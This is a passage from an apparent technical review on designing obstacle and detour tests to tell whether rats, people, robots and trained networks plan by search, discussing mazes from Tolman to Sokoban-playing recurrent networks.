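In a maze like that, the second trial is more informative than the first. Suppose the agent meets the wall at (5,6), goes back to the start and tries again. A planner has corrected its map and goes down, while an agent with a successor representation will probably go up again. The tree-search agent in *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* updates its map immediately after visiting a location, which makes such a quick correction possible.

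Full visibility makes the test fair to a planner, but it also lets a reactive network respond to a distant wall. An early turn therefore shows that the agent used information about the far end of the route, but not that it compared routes.

The agent's moves after it touches the wall are weaker evidence of planning, because a wall follower also turns when something stops it. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, faced a similar problem and scored only a mouse's first visit to each junction on each trial, to reduce the chance that the mouse was correcting a recent mistake. They also left out the option of turning back, because the mice rarely took it.

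Learning during the test can hide the differences between the explanations. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how quickly three kinds of agent should adapt to a new maze. A planner adapts as soon as its map is correct. An agent with a successor representation needs several trials for the correction to reach the starting point, and a model-free agent with cached values needs many. If the experimenter averages ten trials on one layout, a fast learner can look like a planner.

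With a trained network, the experimenter should switch off learning and clear the network's memory before each trial, because a recurrent network can retain information about a wall from the previous trial even when its weights are fixed. Only the first trial on each layout counts. With animals, this rule leaves very little data, and Pereira and colleagues give that as one reason older tests of planning revealed little about how brains plan. But an experimenter can restore a network from a saved copy and so observe thousands of first trials with the same agent.

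### Letting a computer choose the mazes

Several groups have chosen mazes by calculation. Pereira and colleagues wanted to distinguish mice that head straight for the goal from mice that follow the shortest available path. Their apparatus was a 6×6 grid of towers joined by removable walkways. For a mouse at location l with goal g, let V be the set of moves that most reduce the straight-line distance and S the set that most reduce the path length. The pair is informative if no move belongs to both sets:

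$$S(l,g) \cap V(l,g) = \varnothing$$

They generated about 170,000 random mazes and scored each by the fraction of all location–goal pairs that were informative, leaving out locations with fewer than three exits. The practice board above is a poor test by this rule because only (2,4) and (2,5) are informative when the goal is at (7,4).

The highest-scoring mazes were unsuitable for another reason. They tended to be one long corridor folded into the grid, so the mouse mostly had to decide which way to go along it. Pereira and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the fraction of all shortest paths that pass through each location, and preferred mazes in which this fraction was similar everywhere. They then picked two mazes for which no other generated maze scored better on one measure without scoring worse on the other. The maze they had first designed by hand fell far short of this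 standard.

Their score distinguishes straight-line navigation from taking the shortest path, but it doesn't distinguish search from other ways of finding that path. They chose a new goal at random on each trial, so an agent with one set of cached values would fail, but an agent that stored separate values for each goal could still pass. They think this is unlikely in mice because it would take so much experience, but that argument is weaker for a network with a billion training steps. It would help to add or remove one walkway in each session, as they suggest, to build up a large collection of detours and shortcuts.

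In the maze with removable sections, de Cothi and colleagues used 25 layouts in a fixed order, chosen after a pilot study with rats to make the differences between layouts as large as possible. The order matters because an agent carries its habits from one layout to the next. Their simulated agents did well when the best moves were mostly the same as on the previous layout, and had particular difficulty when the two conflicted. A new layout is therefore a poor test if the old habit still works on it, even if it looks very different from the previous one.

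In *Approximate planning in spatial search* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues, 2024), people searched mazes for an exit hidden in one of several rooms. In the second experiment, every direction from the starting point led to a room of the same size after the same number of steps, so rules based on distance or size gave no reason to prefer one direction. The directions differed only in what the person could reach afterwards.

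This design made the evidence much stronger. Kryven and colleagues compared models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to people's actual choices. In the first experiment, where most mazes had only two rooms, the best planning model beat the best simple rule by 47. In the second, it won by 262, with only about 17% more decisions. But they tested just seven simple rules, and they say that nobody could list every rule a person might invent.

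Making a maze harder is a different aim from making it diagnostic. *Adversarial Plannning* (2022) looked for the most damaging place to put a wall by trying every cell on the planned path in 500 random mazes. One extra wall made the path longer in about two thirds of cases. Sometimes one wall was not enough, because there was another route of the same length. On the example grid without the wall at (4,2), closing the upper route would not make the shortest path longer, but an agent with a cached route would still walk into the block. Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for environments where agents with good average scores fail. Such failures reveal weaknesses, but they are evidence that an agent doesn't search only if an agent that does search would have succeeded in the same environment.

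An experimenter could extend the calculation of informative pairs to wall changes by programming a simple version of each rival, running them all through thousands of random changes, and keeping the changes where no rival makes the same move as a searcher. The result would still depend on which layout rules the experimenter thought to include.

### What nine correct turns out of ten show

Suppose an experimenter prepares ten different boards, each with a blocked route, and the agent makes the correct first turn on nine. The strength of this evidence depends on how probable that result is under each explanation.

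Say that a searcher turns correctly with probability 0.95 on each board, and an agent with a cached route with probability 0.05. Neither figure is 0 or 1, because agents sometimes act at random or make mistakes. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of the result under search by its probability under a cached route:

$$\frac{0.95^9 \times 0.05}{0.05^9 \times 0.95} = 19^8 \approx 17\ \text{billion}$$

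Each correct turn multiplies the ratio by 19, and the single wrong turn divides it by 19. Even an experimenter who strongly doubted that the agent was searching should now consider a cached route very unlikely.

Suppose the agent uses a layout rule that covers these blocks and, like search, gives the correct turn with probability 0.95. Each turn, correct or wrong, is then equally probable under both explanations, so the likelihood ratio between search and the rule stays at 1 no matter how many boards of this kind the test includes.

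To distinguish them, the experimenter needs layouts where the rule no longer works. If the rule does no better than chance there and search remains as good as before, the same nine correct turns give

$$\frac{0.95^9 \times 0.05}{0.5^{10}} \approx 32$$

This evidence is useful but far from conclusive. Someone who initially thought the rule ten times as likely as search would now favour search by only about 3 to 1. Search may also get worse on strange layouts, particularly if it relies on learned values. If search's probability of a correct turn falls to 0.7, the likelihood ratio drops to about 12.

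In a real study, the probabilities should come from models. de Cothi and colleagues moved each simulated agent along the path that a rat or person had actually taken and, at every step, converted the agent's values into probabilities for the available moves. The usual formula, called softmax, makes each probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ controls how random the choices are. On the practice board with the A walls added, the shortest route takes 10 more moves after a step down from (2,4) and 12 after any other step. With τ = 0.5, a searcher turns down with probability

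$$\frac{e^{-10/0.5}}{e^{-10/0.5} + 3e^{-12/0.5}} \approx 0.95$$

An agent that uses its old values, with the same τ, turns down with a probability of about 0.02.

Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the trials are independent. If an agent always takes its highest-scoring action and starts each trial with its memory cleared, it makes the same move every time it sees the same board. Ten correct turns on one board then give no more evidence than one, which favours search over a cached route by 19 to 1. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) partly addresses this by testing the same shortcut in 100 simulated environments that looked different to the agent. This guards against success that depends on one appearance, but all 100 environments share the same geometry, so a rule that fits that geometry can succeed in every one.

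Even with varied mazes, very large likelihood ratios should be interpreted cautiously. Taken literally, the lead of 47 in the first experiment by Kryven and colleagues corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10²⁰, but they called the difference small and designed a better set of mazes. Their calculation treated all of a person's decisions as independent, and the ratio between two models can be enormous even if neither describes what people do.

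### What counts as unfamiliar

The ratio of 32 depends on the claim that the layouts were unfamiliar to the agent, which requires more than the agent never having seen them. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018) generated 1,100 random maps with one method, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and tested on the remaining 100. A memorised route would not work on the test maps, but any rule that worked on most of the training maps probably would, because the same method produced both sets.

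*HRM-Agent* (2025) trained its agent on random mazes in which five doors opened and closed while the agent was moving. Each door had a 5% chance of changing at every step, so on average one door changed every four steps. There are so many possible mazes that the agent is unlikely to have memorised the best path for each. However, an agent trained this way meets closed passages throughout its training and could learn rules for dealing with them, so a closed passage on a new map would be a familiar problem.

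The structure of some mazes favours a particular rule. *From Memories to Maps* also used tree-shaped mazes, in which paths branch but never rejoin. Learning was more stable there than on open grids, and the paper suggests this may be because an agent in an unknown place can move back towards the trunk until it recognises where it is. That rule would still work in new trees of any size.

The experimenter can keep a whole class of shapes out of training, for example every layout in which walls join the central block to the edge of the board. This is better than holding back individual maps, but it relies on a person's idea of which layouts are alike. A convolutional network might process the new barrier as a familiar corner next to a familiar edge, so a rule learned from those pieces could work on a shape that was absent from training.

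Uncertainty about whether the layouts were familiar to the agent limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten were familiar, in which case the rule predicts 0.95, and an 80% chance that it predicts 0.5. The probability of nine correct turns under the rule is then a weighted average of the two cases, and the ratio in favour of search falls from 32 to about 4.4. Testing more layouts of the same kind can't raise it above 1/0.2 = 5, because the rule predicts the same high score as search if the layouts were familiar. The experimenter can get past that limit only by learning more about which layouts were already familiar to the agent.

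A comparison agent can help check whether the test layouts are unfamiliar enough. The experimenter trains a small reactive network, with no memory and few layers, on the same mazes and gives it the same test. If it also turns correctly on nine boards out of ten, the layouts were too familiar to distinguish planning from reacting. If it turns correctly on about half, the experimenter has measured the 0.5 figure for that network instead of guessing it. A larger network could still have learned better rules from the same training, so the comparison agent should be as capable as possible without being able to search. Nobody knows exactly how large a network can be before it is able to search.

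## What obstacle tests have found in animals, robots and learning agents

Psychologists were blocking familiar routes in mazes long before anyone trained a network to run a maze. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik gave rats three routes to food. The sketch below is not to scale.

```
               food
                |
    +-----------+
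    |           |
    |           B
    |           |
    |           +-------+
  path 3        |       |
    |           A     path 2
    |           |       |
    +-----------+-------+
                |
              start
```

Path 1 runs straight up the middle and is the shortest. Path 2 rejoins it between points A and B. Path 3 is the longest and joins it after B. A block at A therefore closes only path 1, while a block at B closes paths 1 and 2.

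On the first day, the rats explored the open maze and came to prefer the shorter paths. From day 2 to day 14, the experimenters put a block at A. A rat that ran into it had to return to the fork and choose again, and the rats learned to choose path 2. On day 15, the experimenters moved the block to B. A rat relying on habit would find path 1 blocked, take path 2 as it had learned to do, and run into the same block again. Most of the rats took path 3 instead.

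From this and other evidence, Tolman argued that rats have a flexible internal representation of how places connect, which he called a "cognitive map". Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, find the evidence from brain recordings compelling, particularly recordings of cells that fire when an animal is at a certain place, but note that other researchers have disputed the behavioural evidence. An animal can have a map without searching it, so showing that it searches the map requires separate evidence.

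### How a map could produce the detour

*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) describes a simulated rat that learns Tolman and Honzik's task. As the rat explores, the model links units that stand for neighbouring places. When the rat has to choose a direction, the unit for the food sends out a signal that spreads backward through the links and weakens at each one. The rat goes in the direction the strongest signal comes from.

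Suppose the signal loses a tenth of its strength at each link, and the three paths are 10, 14 and 20 links long from the fork to the food. The signals reaching the fork are 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23 and 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. Once the model includes a block at A, the signal along path 1 disappears and the signal along path 2 is the strongest. A block at B cuts the stretch that paths 1 and 2 share, so only the signal along path 3 reaches the fork. The simulated rat then takes path 3, even though it has never reached the block at B from path 2.

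Martinet and colleagues describe this as a simple breadth-first search. The search starts from the goal and runs again each time the animal has to choose, so it fits the definition of decision-time planning reasonably well, although it doesn't list the routes and score them one by one. The simulation shows that searching a learned map would be enough to produce the detour, but it doesn't show that the rats searched this way.

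Some of the rival agents fail on day 15. An agent with cached values has learned nothing bad about path 2. An agent with a successor representation corrects its predictions only for the places it has just walked through on path 1, so it still expects path 2 to lead to food. But two of the modified agents that Russek and colleagues simulated could succeed. One recomputes its predictions from single-step transitions, and the other replays remembered moves between choices. A rat has time for replay because it must walk back down path 1 before it reaches the fork. The maze test therefore can't distinguish planning at the fork from fast background planning on the way there.

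Spiers and Gilbert list further ways to reroute without a tree search. An animal that can see the goal along another path can approach it. It may also keep track of the direction and straight-line distance to the goal, or recall one recent journey in full. A sense of direction would not explain Tolman and Honzik's result by itself, because the food lies straight ahead from the fork and the direction doesn't favour path 3 over path 2. Recalling a journey comes closer to explaining it, because a rat that remembers each route as a chain of places might reject any chain that contains the place where it was just stopped. That would be a very small search, over two remembered routes, and would need no map.

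### The lamp in the sunburst maze

In 1946, Tolman's group reported that rats could take a shortcut they had never travelled. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round platform and follow a runway with several right-angled turns to food. After five trials, the experimenters blocked the runway and opened a fan of new corridors, which gave the "sunburst" maze its name. The rats tended to choose the corridor that led most directly to the food.

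In Tolman's sunburst maze experiment, the only light in the room came from a desk lamp behind the reward, in both training and the test. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, point out that a rat could have succeeded by walking towards the light. When they had people explore virtual mazes with the same geometry, participants without a distinctive cue near the goal did not pick the most direct corridor. A later review of replication attempts, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting.

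This removes one of the main supports for the idea that rats have a map with distances and angles, and it shows that a detail of the room can produce behaviour that a tester would count as foresight. It doesn't refute the 1930 experiment, because the detour maze requires an animal to choose among paths it already knows, while the sunburst maze requires it to work out a direction across ground it has never visited. An agent that searches a map of known links would pass the detour maze and fail the sunburst maze.

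### What the brain does at a detour

Unlike rats, people can be asked when they changed their plans. Spiers and Maguire scanned London taxi drivers' brains while they drove through a detailed simulation of the city, then replayed the journey and asked what they had been thinking. The drivers did not always report replanning when they discovered a change. The front of the prefrontal cortex was more active during replanning than during uneventful driving, and unexpected changes were associated with activity in a region on the right side of the prefrontal cortex.

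In a study by Iaria and colleagues, fences in a virtual environment moved between journeys, sometimes across the person's route and sometimes to a place where they made no difference. An obstacle test needs this second condition as a control. Activity rose in the right lateral prefrontal cortex when the change affected the route, while changes of layout alone produced responses further back in the brain, so people process a detour differently from a change that doesn't affect their route.

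Spiers and Gilbert review nine brain-imaging studies of forced detours. All nine found more prefrontal activity, but its role is unclear. None found more activity in the hippocampus, which contains place cells and might be expected to simulate new routes. Several studies compared whole periods with and without barriers, so the extra prefrontal activity may reflect expecting a barrier or driving on an unfamiliar road afterwards. Even when activity rises at the detour itself, the increase could come from comparing routes or just from suppressing the old one.

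### Dyna and the moving gap

The experimenter knows exactly what an artificial agent computes. Sutton tested Dyna-Q, the agent that also updates its stored values with simulated moves, in two mazes whose walls change. In the "blocking maze" that he and Barto describe in their textbook, a wall with one gap on the right separates the start from the goal. After 1,000 time steps, that gap closes and another opens on the left.

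```
before step 1,000         after step 1,000
. . . . . . . . G         . . . . . . . . G
. . . . . . . . .         . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . .         . . . . . . . . .
# # # # # # # # .         . # # # # # # # #
. . . . . . . . .         . . . . . . . . .
. . . S . . . . .         . . . S . . . . .
```

The agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and then starts again. The shortest route takes 10 moves at first and 16 after the change, so even a perfect agent would earn rewards more slowly after the change. The learning curves, which plot total reward against time, rise as the agent learns the first route. They go flat when the gap closes, because the agent wanders below the wall and earns nothing, then rise again less steeply once it has found the left gap.

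The flat stretch has two causes. First, Dyna-Q observes only its own cell, so it detects the closed gap only by bumping into it. This changes one entry in its record, which now shows that moving up from the cell below the gap leaves the agent in place. Second, simulated moves take time to spread this change through the 180 stored values, one for each of the four actions in the 45 open cells other than the goal. The agent makes 50 simulated moves after each real one, so it revisits at most 50 values at a time, and each visit shifts a value only part of the way towards its new estimate. Meanwhile, the agent keeps acting on values that still favour the old route.

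The other cause is that the agent has no record of a gap on the left, so even with perfectly updated values, its record contains no route to the goal. This problem does not depend on when the agent plans. A decision-time planner with the same record would also walk to the closed gap and have to explore, and would differ only in how quickly it used each discovery.

The "shortcut maze" shows the effect of an outdated record more clearly. For the first 3,000 steps the only gap is on the left, and then a second one opens on the right. Dyna-Q never found the shortcut. The right side was still closed in its record, and the more it planned with that record, the more firmly it kept to the left. An agent that makes a random move one time in ten, split equally among four directions, has a 0.025⁵ chance of making five random moves to the right in a row, or about one in 100 million.

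A modified agent, Dyna-Q+, did find the shortcut. In its simulated moves, it adds a bonus to the reward of any action it hasn't tried for a while:

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried the action and κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.001, an action that has gone untried for 2,500 steps gets a bonus of 0.05. This looks small beside the reward of 1 at the goal. But according to the record, pushing against the wall leaves the agent where it was, so in simulation it can push again and collect the bonus repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the repeated bonuses are worth up to 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1, as much as reaching the goal. The agent eventually walks over to test the wall, and one day the wall is gone.

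Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ choose their real moves in the same way, but they behave differently in this maze because Dyna-Q+ adds an exploration bonus. An animal that discovers a new opening may likewise have a stronger urge to explore than one that doesn't, even though both choose routes in the same way.

### Barriers for rats, people and mice

De Cothi and colleagues used their maze of removable floor sections to test which of three artificial agents behaves most like a rat or a person. One agent cached values, one used a successor representation, and one searched its current map for the shortest path.

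The successor representation, which looks up stored predictions, matched both species best, as measured by the probability it gave to their moves. People's routes also shared features with the searching agent's. The result is striking because both species rerouted in a task made up of detours and shortcuts, and researchers since Tolman had treated such rerouting as a sign of search.

However, the study is better evidence against perfect search than against search of any kind, because its searching agent always found the best path on its map. A rat that searched only a few sections ahead, or had forgotten part of the layout, would stray from that path, and its moves could then look more like those of an agent with outdated predictions. Deciding between these explanations would require adding a searcher with limited depth and imperfect memory to the comparison.

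Shamash and colleagues found another source of early detours in *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations* (2021). They put mice on an open platform with a wall between them and a shelter, and triggered escapes with a threatening stimulus. At first the mice ran towards the shelter and went around the wall only when they reached it. Within 20 minutes, they ran straight to the edge of the wall and then turned towards the shelter. By the usual standard, this looks like a planned route, because the mice leave the direct line long before the wall would stop them.

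The researchers then took the wall away. The mice kept running to where its edge had been, even though the direct path was open. They had memorised a subgoal, a point to reach on the way to the shelter. They had learned its location during spontaneous runs to the shelter while exploring. Shamash and colleagues report that neither repeating a practised movement nor building an internal map explained how these memories formed.

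The follow-up study, *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, suggests that the detour depends on having practised a particular part of it. The experimenters stimulated the brain to interrupt particular movements while the mice explored. The mice did not learn the subgoals when runs towards the edges of the obstacle were prevented, but interrupting several other movements had no such effect. A planner that needed only to know where the wall was could have learned that in other ways. The result therefore makes it less likely that the mice's mistake came only from planning with an outdated map that they had no time to check while frightened.

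The mice may still be doing more than repeating a habit. The follow-up concludes that they build subgoals into a map with several levels, and searching over a handful of subgoals would take much less computation than searching over every position on the platform. But the early turn at the edge is not by itself evidence of such a search. Removing the wall was the informative part of the experiment, because the mice kept making a detour they no longer needed.

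### Local Change Adaptation

Machine-learning researchers used the logic of these animal experiments to examine agents that learn a model with a deep network. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. It changes a reward instead of a wall, but it also shows whether the agent can combine one local discovery with what it already knows about the rest of the environment.

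The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2. The test has three phases.

1. Reaching T1 pays 4 and reaching T2 pays 2. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment and learns to prefer T1.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts near T1 and can't leave that neighbourhood, so it discovers the drop but gets no new experience of anywhere else.
3. The agent again starts from all over the environment, with the reward at T1 still at 1.

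An agent that uses a correct model should now head for T2 from most starting points without further practice. An agent with cached values has corrected them only near T1, so from further away it keeps heading for T1 until new experience corrects the remaining values. The LoCA regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best behaviour while it adapts.

MuZero, which searches before every move, did much worse than an ideal model-based agent in a version of Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test and found that PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted poorly. PlaNet plans at decision time, comparing many imagined action sequences each time it acts. DreamerV2 plans in the background by training a policy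 on imagined experience in advance, then acts without comparing sequences.

Two of the three agents that failed therefore certainly search, but they choose badly because the models they learned are wrong. Deep networks train on a store of past experience. If the store still contains old visits to T1, the model keeps learning that T1 gives a reward of 4. If the agent discards the old experience, the network trains only on the area around T1 and forgets the rest of the environment, including the way to T2.

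A later experiment supports this diagnosis. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2023) deleted old experience only from the area around newly observed places. Versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2 with this change to their memory adapted well and passed a test they had previously failed, even though they chose actions in the same way as before.

The repaired DreamerV2 passes LoCA without searching when it chooses an action, because it has had time to retrain its policy on the corrected model. Van Seijen and colleagues offer LoCA as a measure of model-based behaviour, and it detects whether new knowledge changes an agent's decisions in distant states, however that happens. To test for decision-time planning, an experimenter would have to switch off all learning after phase 2, including learning from imagined experience.

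### Planners that stop at the block

In a more recent experiment, planners failed at a blocked corridor. Simsir, Fardinfar and Oguz (2026), in *P3*, studied agents that plan with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible trajectory by removing the noise step by step. The agent generates a plan, carries out the plan's first action, observes the result and plans again.

One test uses a maze with a direct corridor of ten cells and a detour of thirteen. The training data contained 100 demonstrations of each route. The experimenters then blocked the start of the direct corridor and placed a second obstacle further on, which left only the detour free. Several of the methods do a full search at every step, generating 16 candidate plans and carrying out the one that intrudes least on the obstacles.

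| Method | Reached the goal | Reached it without entering an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, obstacles ignored | 76% | 0% |
| One plan, corrected to avoid obstacles | 26% | 11% |
| Best of 16 new plans | 55% | 1% |
| 16 new plans, filtered as they form | 76% | 0% |
| One plan kept and repaired | 58% | 24% |
| Best of 16 plans kept from step to step | 35% | 20% |
| P3 (16 plans kept and filtered) | 45% | 21% |

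No method did well, and the ones that generated new plans at every step almost never completed the detour cleanly. The agents whose plans were corrected to avoid obstacles often stopped in front of the block and could stay there through several rounds of planning. An observer who saw an agent run up to a wall and stand still, with an open route to one side, would probably conclude that it couldn't plan.

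The design explains much of this. Each eight-step plan covers about 0.07 units of the maze, while the block is 1.2 units across, roughly 17 times as long. No plan reaches the far side of the block, let alone the end of the detour. Stopping violates no constraint, so a plan that goes nowhere is acceptable. The agent is like the searcher on the example grid that looks only a few moves ahead and enters the pocket.

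The agents also rarely generated plans that took the detour. Half of the demonstrations used it, but the model entered it in only about 1% of unguided runs. At the fork, the choice depended strongly on the agent's velocity. From rest, 99% of 256 sampled plans headed for the direct corridor. When the agent started with the downward velocity seen in the detour demonstrations, all of the plans headed for the detour. If 1% of plans take the detour, the probability that 16 independent samples include at least one such plan is only 1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%. Keeping plans from one step to the next helped because an agent that had found the detour didn't have to find it again.

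Longer plans were not enough either. In a larger maze, with plans of 64 steps, Simsir and colleagues blocked the direct corridor, leaving a detour of 13.8 units instead of the original 9.0. With every sampling method, the agent drove through the block in all 25 trials. The model had been trained on demonstrations of shortest paths, and no method found the detour among the 16 plans it considered.

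The agents could drive through the added obstacles because they were not physical. The simulator enforced the maze's own walls, but the block existed only as a rule that the agents should obey. An agent that reaches the goal 76% of the time but never cleanly has therefore mostly ignored the block. This also makes the test less like Tolman and Honzik's, in which a rat that ran into the block had to do something else. Even so, the test shows that an agent can compare alternatives at every step and still miss a detour if its plans are too short or none of them includes the detour.

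Planners can go wrong at an obstacle even with a full view of the map. *Pathfinding in stochastic environments* (Skrynnik, 2022) describes a robot that recomputes the shortest path with A\* after every move, in a building where people open and close a door. When the door is shut, the robot starts on the detour. Three steps later the door opens, the direct route becomes the shortest, and the robot turns back. The door may be shut again by the time it arrives. The robot may go back and forth indefinitely, even though each choice is optimal for the map at that moment.

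Skrynnik compared such planners with a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning, on grids where the agent sees only an 11×11 patch and obstacles appear and vanish unpredictably. The trained network coped better as the number of obstacles grew, partly because it had learned to wait for a passage to clear. The planner was preferable when changes were rare. A test that moves walls repeatedly during a trial could therefore rank a non-planner above a planner, because the planner computes each new path as if the walls will stay where they are.

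### A reactive policy that gets through

The opposite error is to assume that a successful agent plans ahead. Jeong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to steer a wheeled robot around obstacles, as part of the larger navigation system described in *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection*. The network receives the direction and distance of its target and a map of the 6.4 by 6.4 metre area around the robot. From these it computes a forward speed and a turning speed in a single pass.

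The researchers tested it in simulation on a field 60 metres square, with 80 cylinders and 60 short walls, and targets 5 to 20 metres away. They ran four classical methods on the same local map.

- The dynamic window approach (DWA) predicts where a range of possible speeds would take the robot over a short time and picks the best.
- Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples many short sequences of commands and combines them, giving more weight to the better ones.
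- The timed elastic band (TEB) bends a whole trajectory away from obstacles.
- The artificial potential field (APF) looks no steps ahead. It treats the target as attracting the robot and the obstacles as repelling it.

| Method | Reached the target | Collided | Got stuck or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.0% |
| APF | 57.4% | 7.8% | 34.5% |
| TEB | 55.4% | 37.5% | 6.9% |
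| DWA | 24.1% | 73.1% | 0.7% |
| MPPI | 3.4% | 86.1% | 0.4% |

The two methods that compare short predicted sequences came last, behind both methods that don't compare future moves. This is the opposite of the ranking we would expect if success on an obstacle course measured planning.

Training gave the policy little incentive to plan. Jeong and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.96, lower than usual, to favour "immediate reactive obstacle avoidance over long-term planning". At 15 decisions per second, a reward three seconds away counts for 0.96⁴⁵ ≈ 16% of an immediate one, and the robot can cover only 1.5 metres in that time. They also rewarded the policy directly for steering towards the side with more room. These rewards taught it something close to a heuristic of heading for the target and turning to the wider side when something is in the way.

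The policy's map keeps earlier sensor readings and fades them by a tenth at each step, so a reading that is ten steps old still has about 35% of its strength. The map therefore still shows an obstacle that has just dropped out of view. This memory involves no comparison of future moves, and it may account for some of the policy's success.

The course also suited such a rule. The policy had trained among the same kinds of cylinders and walls. The obstacles stood at least 2 metres apart, and the robot is about 1 metre long and 0.9 metres wide, so there was always a way round each one and the walls never formed a deep dead end. APF still got stuck in a third of its runs, which shows that the course could trap a robot following a cruder rule, but a robot could get through without comparing whole routes.

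The planners' scores are harder to interpret. Jeong and colleagues attribute the failures of DWA and MPPI to predictions too short to anticipate the layout, but poor tuning could also explain them. Collision rates of 73% and 86% are surprisingly high for methods that try to predict collisions before moving. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its breakdown by distance implies average success rates of about 47% for APF and TEB, 18% for DWA and 2.5% for MPPI, all lower than in its main table. The learned policy's average matches the main table, so its success rate is more reliable than the size of its lead over the planners.

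A better comparison would put a U-shaped wall in the field, small enough for the robot to see all of it on its map from the entrance. A planner that predicts far enough ahead to find a route around the outside should turn away at the entrance. A policy trained only on separate obstacles, each with free space on every side, might well drive in.

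## Does improvement with extra thinking time show search?

A program that searches usually finds better moves when it has more time, while a lookup table gives the same answer regardless of time. Guez and colleagues based a test on this difference. The experimenter gives a trained network a few extra thinking steps at the start of each new Sokoban level and counts how many more levels it solves than without them. The network's weights stay fixed, so further learning can't explain any improvement.

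A reactive policy without memory can't benefit from extra thinking time, because it is in the same state after the wait as before. An improvement therefore shows that the network computed something useful during the wait and kept it, but it doesn't show what the network computed.

Guez and colleagues tested five trained DRCs on the same 5,000 medium levels with up to 10 thinking steps, and success rose by about 5%. A network with an ordinary LSTM, whose memory is not a grid, did not improve. Extra thinking steps therefore don't help every recurrent network, although the ordinary LSTMs also played much worse.

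### The size of the gain

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on the rebuilt DRC(3,3) that Taufeeque and colleagues also describe. After two billion training steps, the network solved 76.6% of 50,000 medium levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with six. This gain of 4.7 percentage points cut the share of failed levels by a fifth. The researchers tried up to 16 thinking steps on these levels, and six gave the best result.

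The net improvement combines gains and losses. The network solved 6.87% of all levels only with six thinking steps, and 2.23% only without them. The paper's text describes the 6.87% as a share of the unsolved levels, but its categories add up to 100% of all levels, so the extra steps let the network solve about 29% of the levels it had failed without them. The network gained about three levels for every one it lost, whereas a random disturbance should have made it lose at least as many as it gained.

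### Three ways a wait could help

Suppose a recurrent network needs a few thinking steps before it turns correctly at (2,4) on the example grid. It might use those steps to search, by forming the upper route, the lower route and the route into the pocket, working out where each leads, and picking one.

The network might instead form a single route, straight through the wall at (5,4), and repair it until it no longer hits anything. Such a network never holds two complete routes, and it stops once its route works. Repair and search overlap, because a network that tries one repair, predicts that it will fail and tries another is searching over partial plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes something close to this in a Sokoban network, where negative values at obstacles erase the last few steps of a plan and let an alternative emerge.

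The third possibility is that the network's memory takes time to settle. Repeating the same local update many times brings the memory towards a stable pattern, and the network can identify the right move only when the pattern is nearly complete. The rule that fills in dead ends works this way. In the simplest case, the network is only warming up. Its memory starts each episode empty, and it plays badly until the memory looks the way it usually does in mid-game.

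### What the network does differently

On average, the levels that needed longer waits also had longer optimal solutions. This counts against a simple warm-up, which should take about the same time on every level. The pattern fits the other explanations equally well, since a longer route takes longer to find, repair or build up by local updates.

Waiting also seems to prevent premature pushes. In levels that the DRC solved only with six thinking steps, the first three boxes reached their targets later with the wait than without it. (The time for the fourth box is not very informative, because an unsolved level usually has no fourth box on a target.) Across all levels, however, boxes arrived sooner with the wait. In one level, the agent without thinking steps first pushed one box to the right. By the time it went back for a second box, a third could no longer reach its target. After a wait,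 it pushed the second box first and solved the level. The wait therefore led the agent to act on consequences it had otherwise missed, though an agent could also miss them because its memory had not yet settled.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also ran A\* on the same levels, using each box's distance to its nearest target as the heuristic. The number of positions A\* expanded was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps the DRC needed. If the DRC examined positions one at a time in roughly the same order as A\*, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A\* expanded more positions.

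This is evidence against one kind of search, but not against search in general. The number of positions A\* expands depends heavily on its heuristic, and the researchers suspect the DRC uses different heuristics. The DRC also updates every square at once, so it could extend several routes in the same tick. A fairer comparison would give A\* a heuristic based on the network's learned values.

Failures that appear only with extra thinking time are harder to reconcile with a careful search. A search that scores plans correctly and keeps the best one found so far never does worse by continuing. The DRC solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more, as if it had overwritten a good plan. But a search can also get worse with more time if its scores are wrong, as MuZero's did in unfamiliar mazes.

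### Pacing

The rebuilt DRC also sometimes delays without being forced to, by walking in a cycle that returns it to an earlier position without moving a box. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a cycle wastes reward unless it leads to better play. Most cycles begin within the first five steps of an episode, and six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early cycles.

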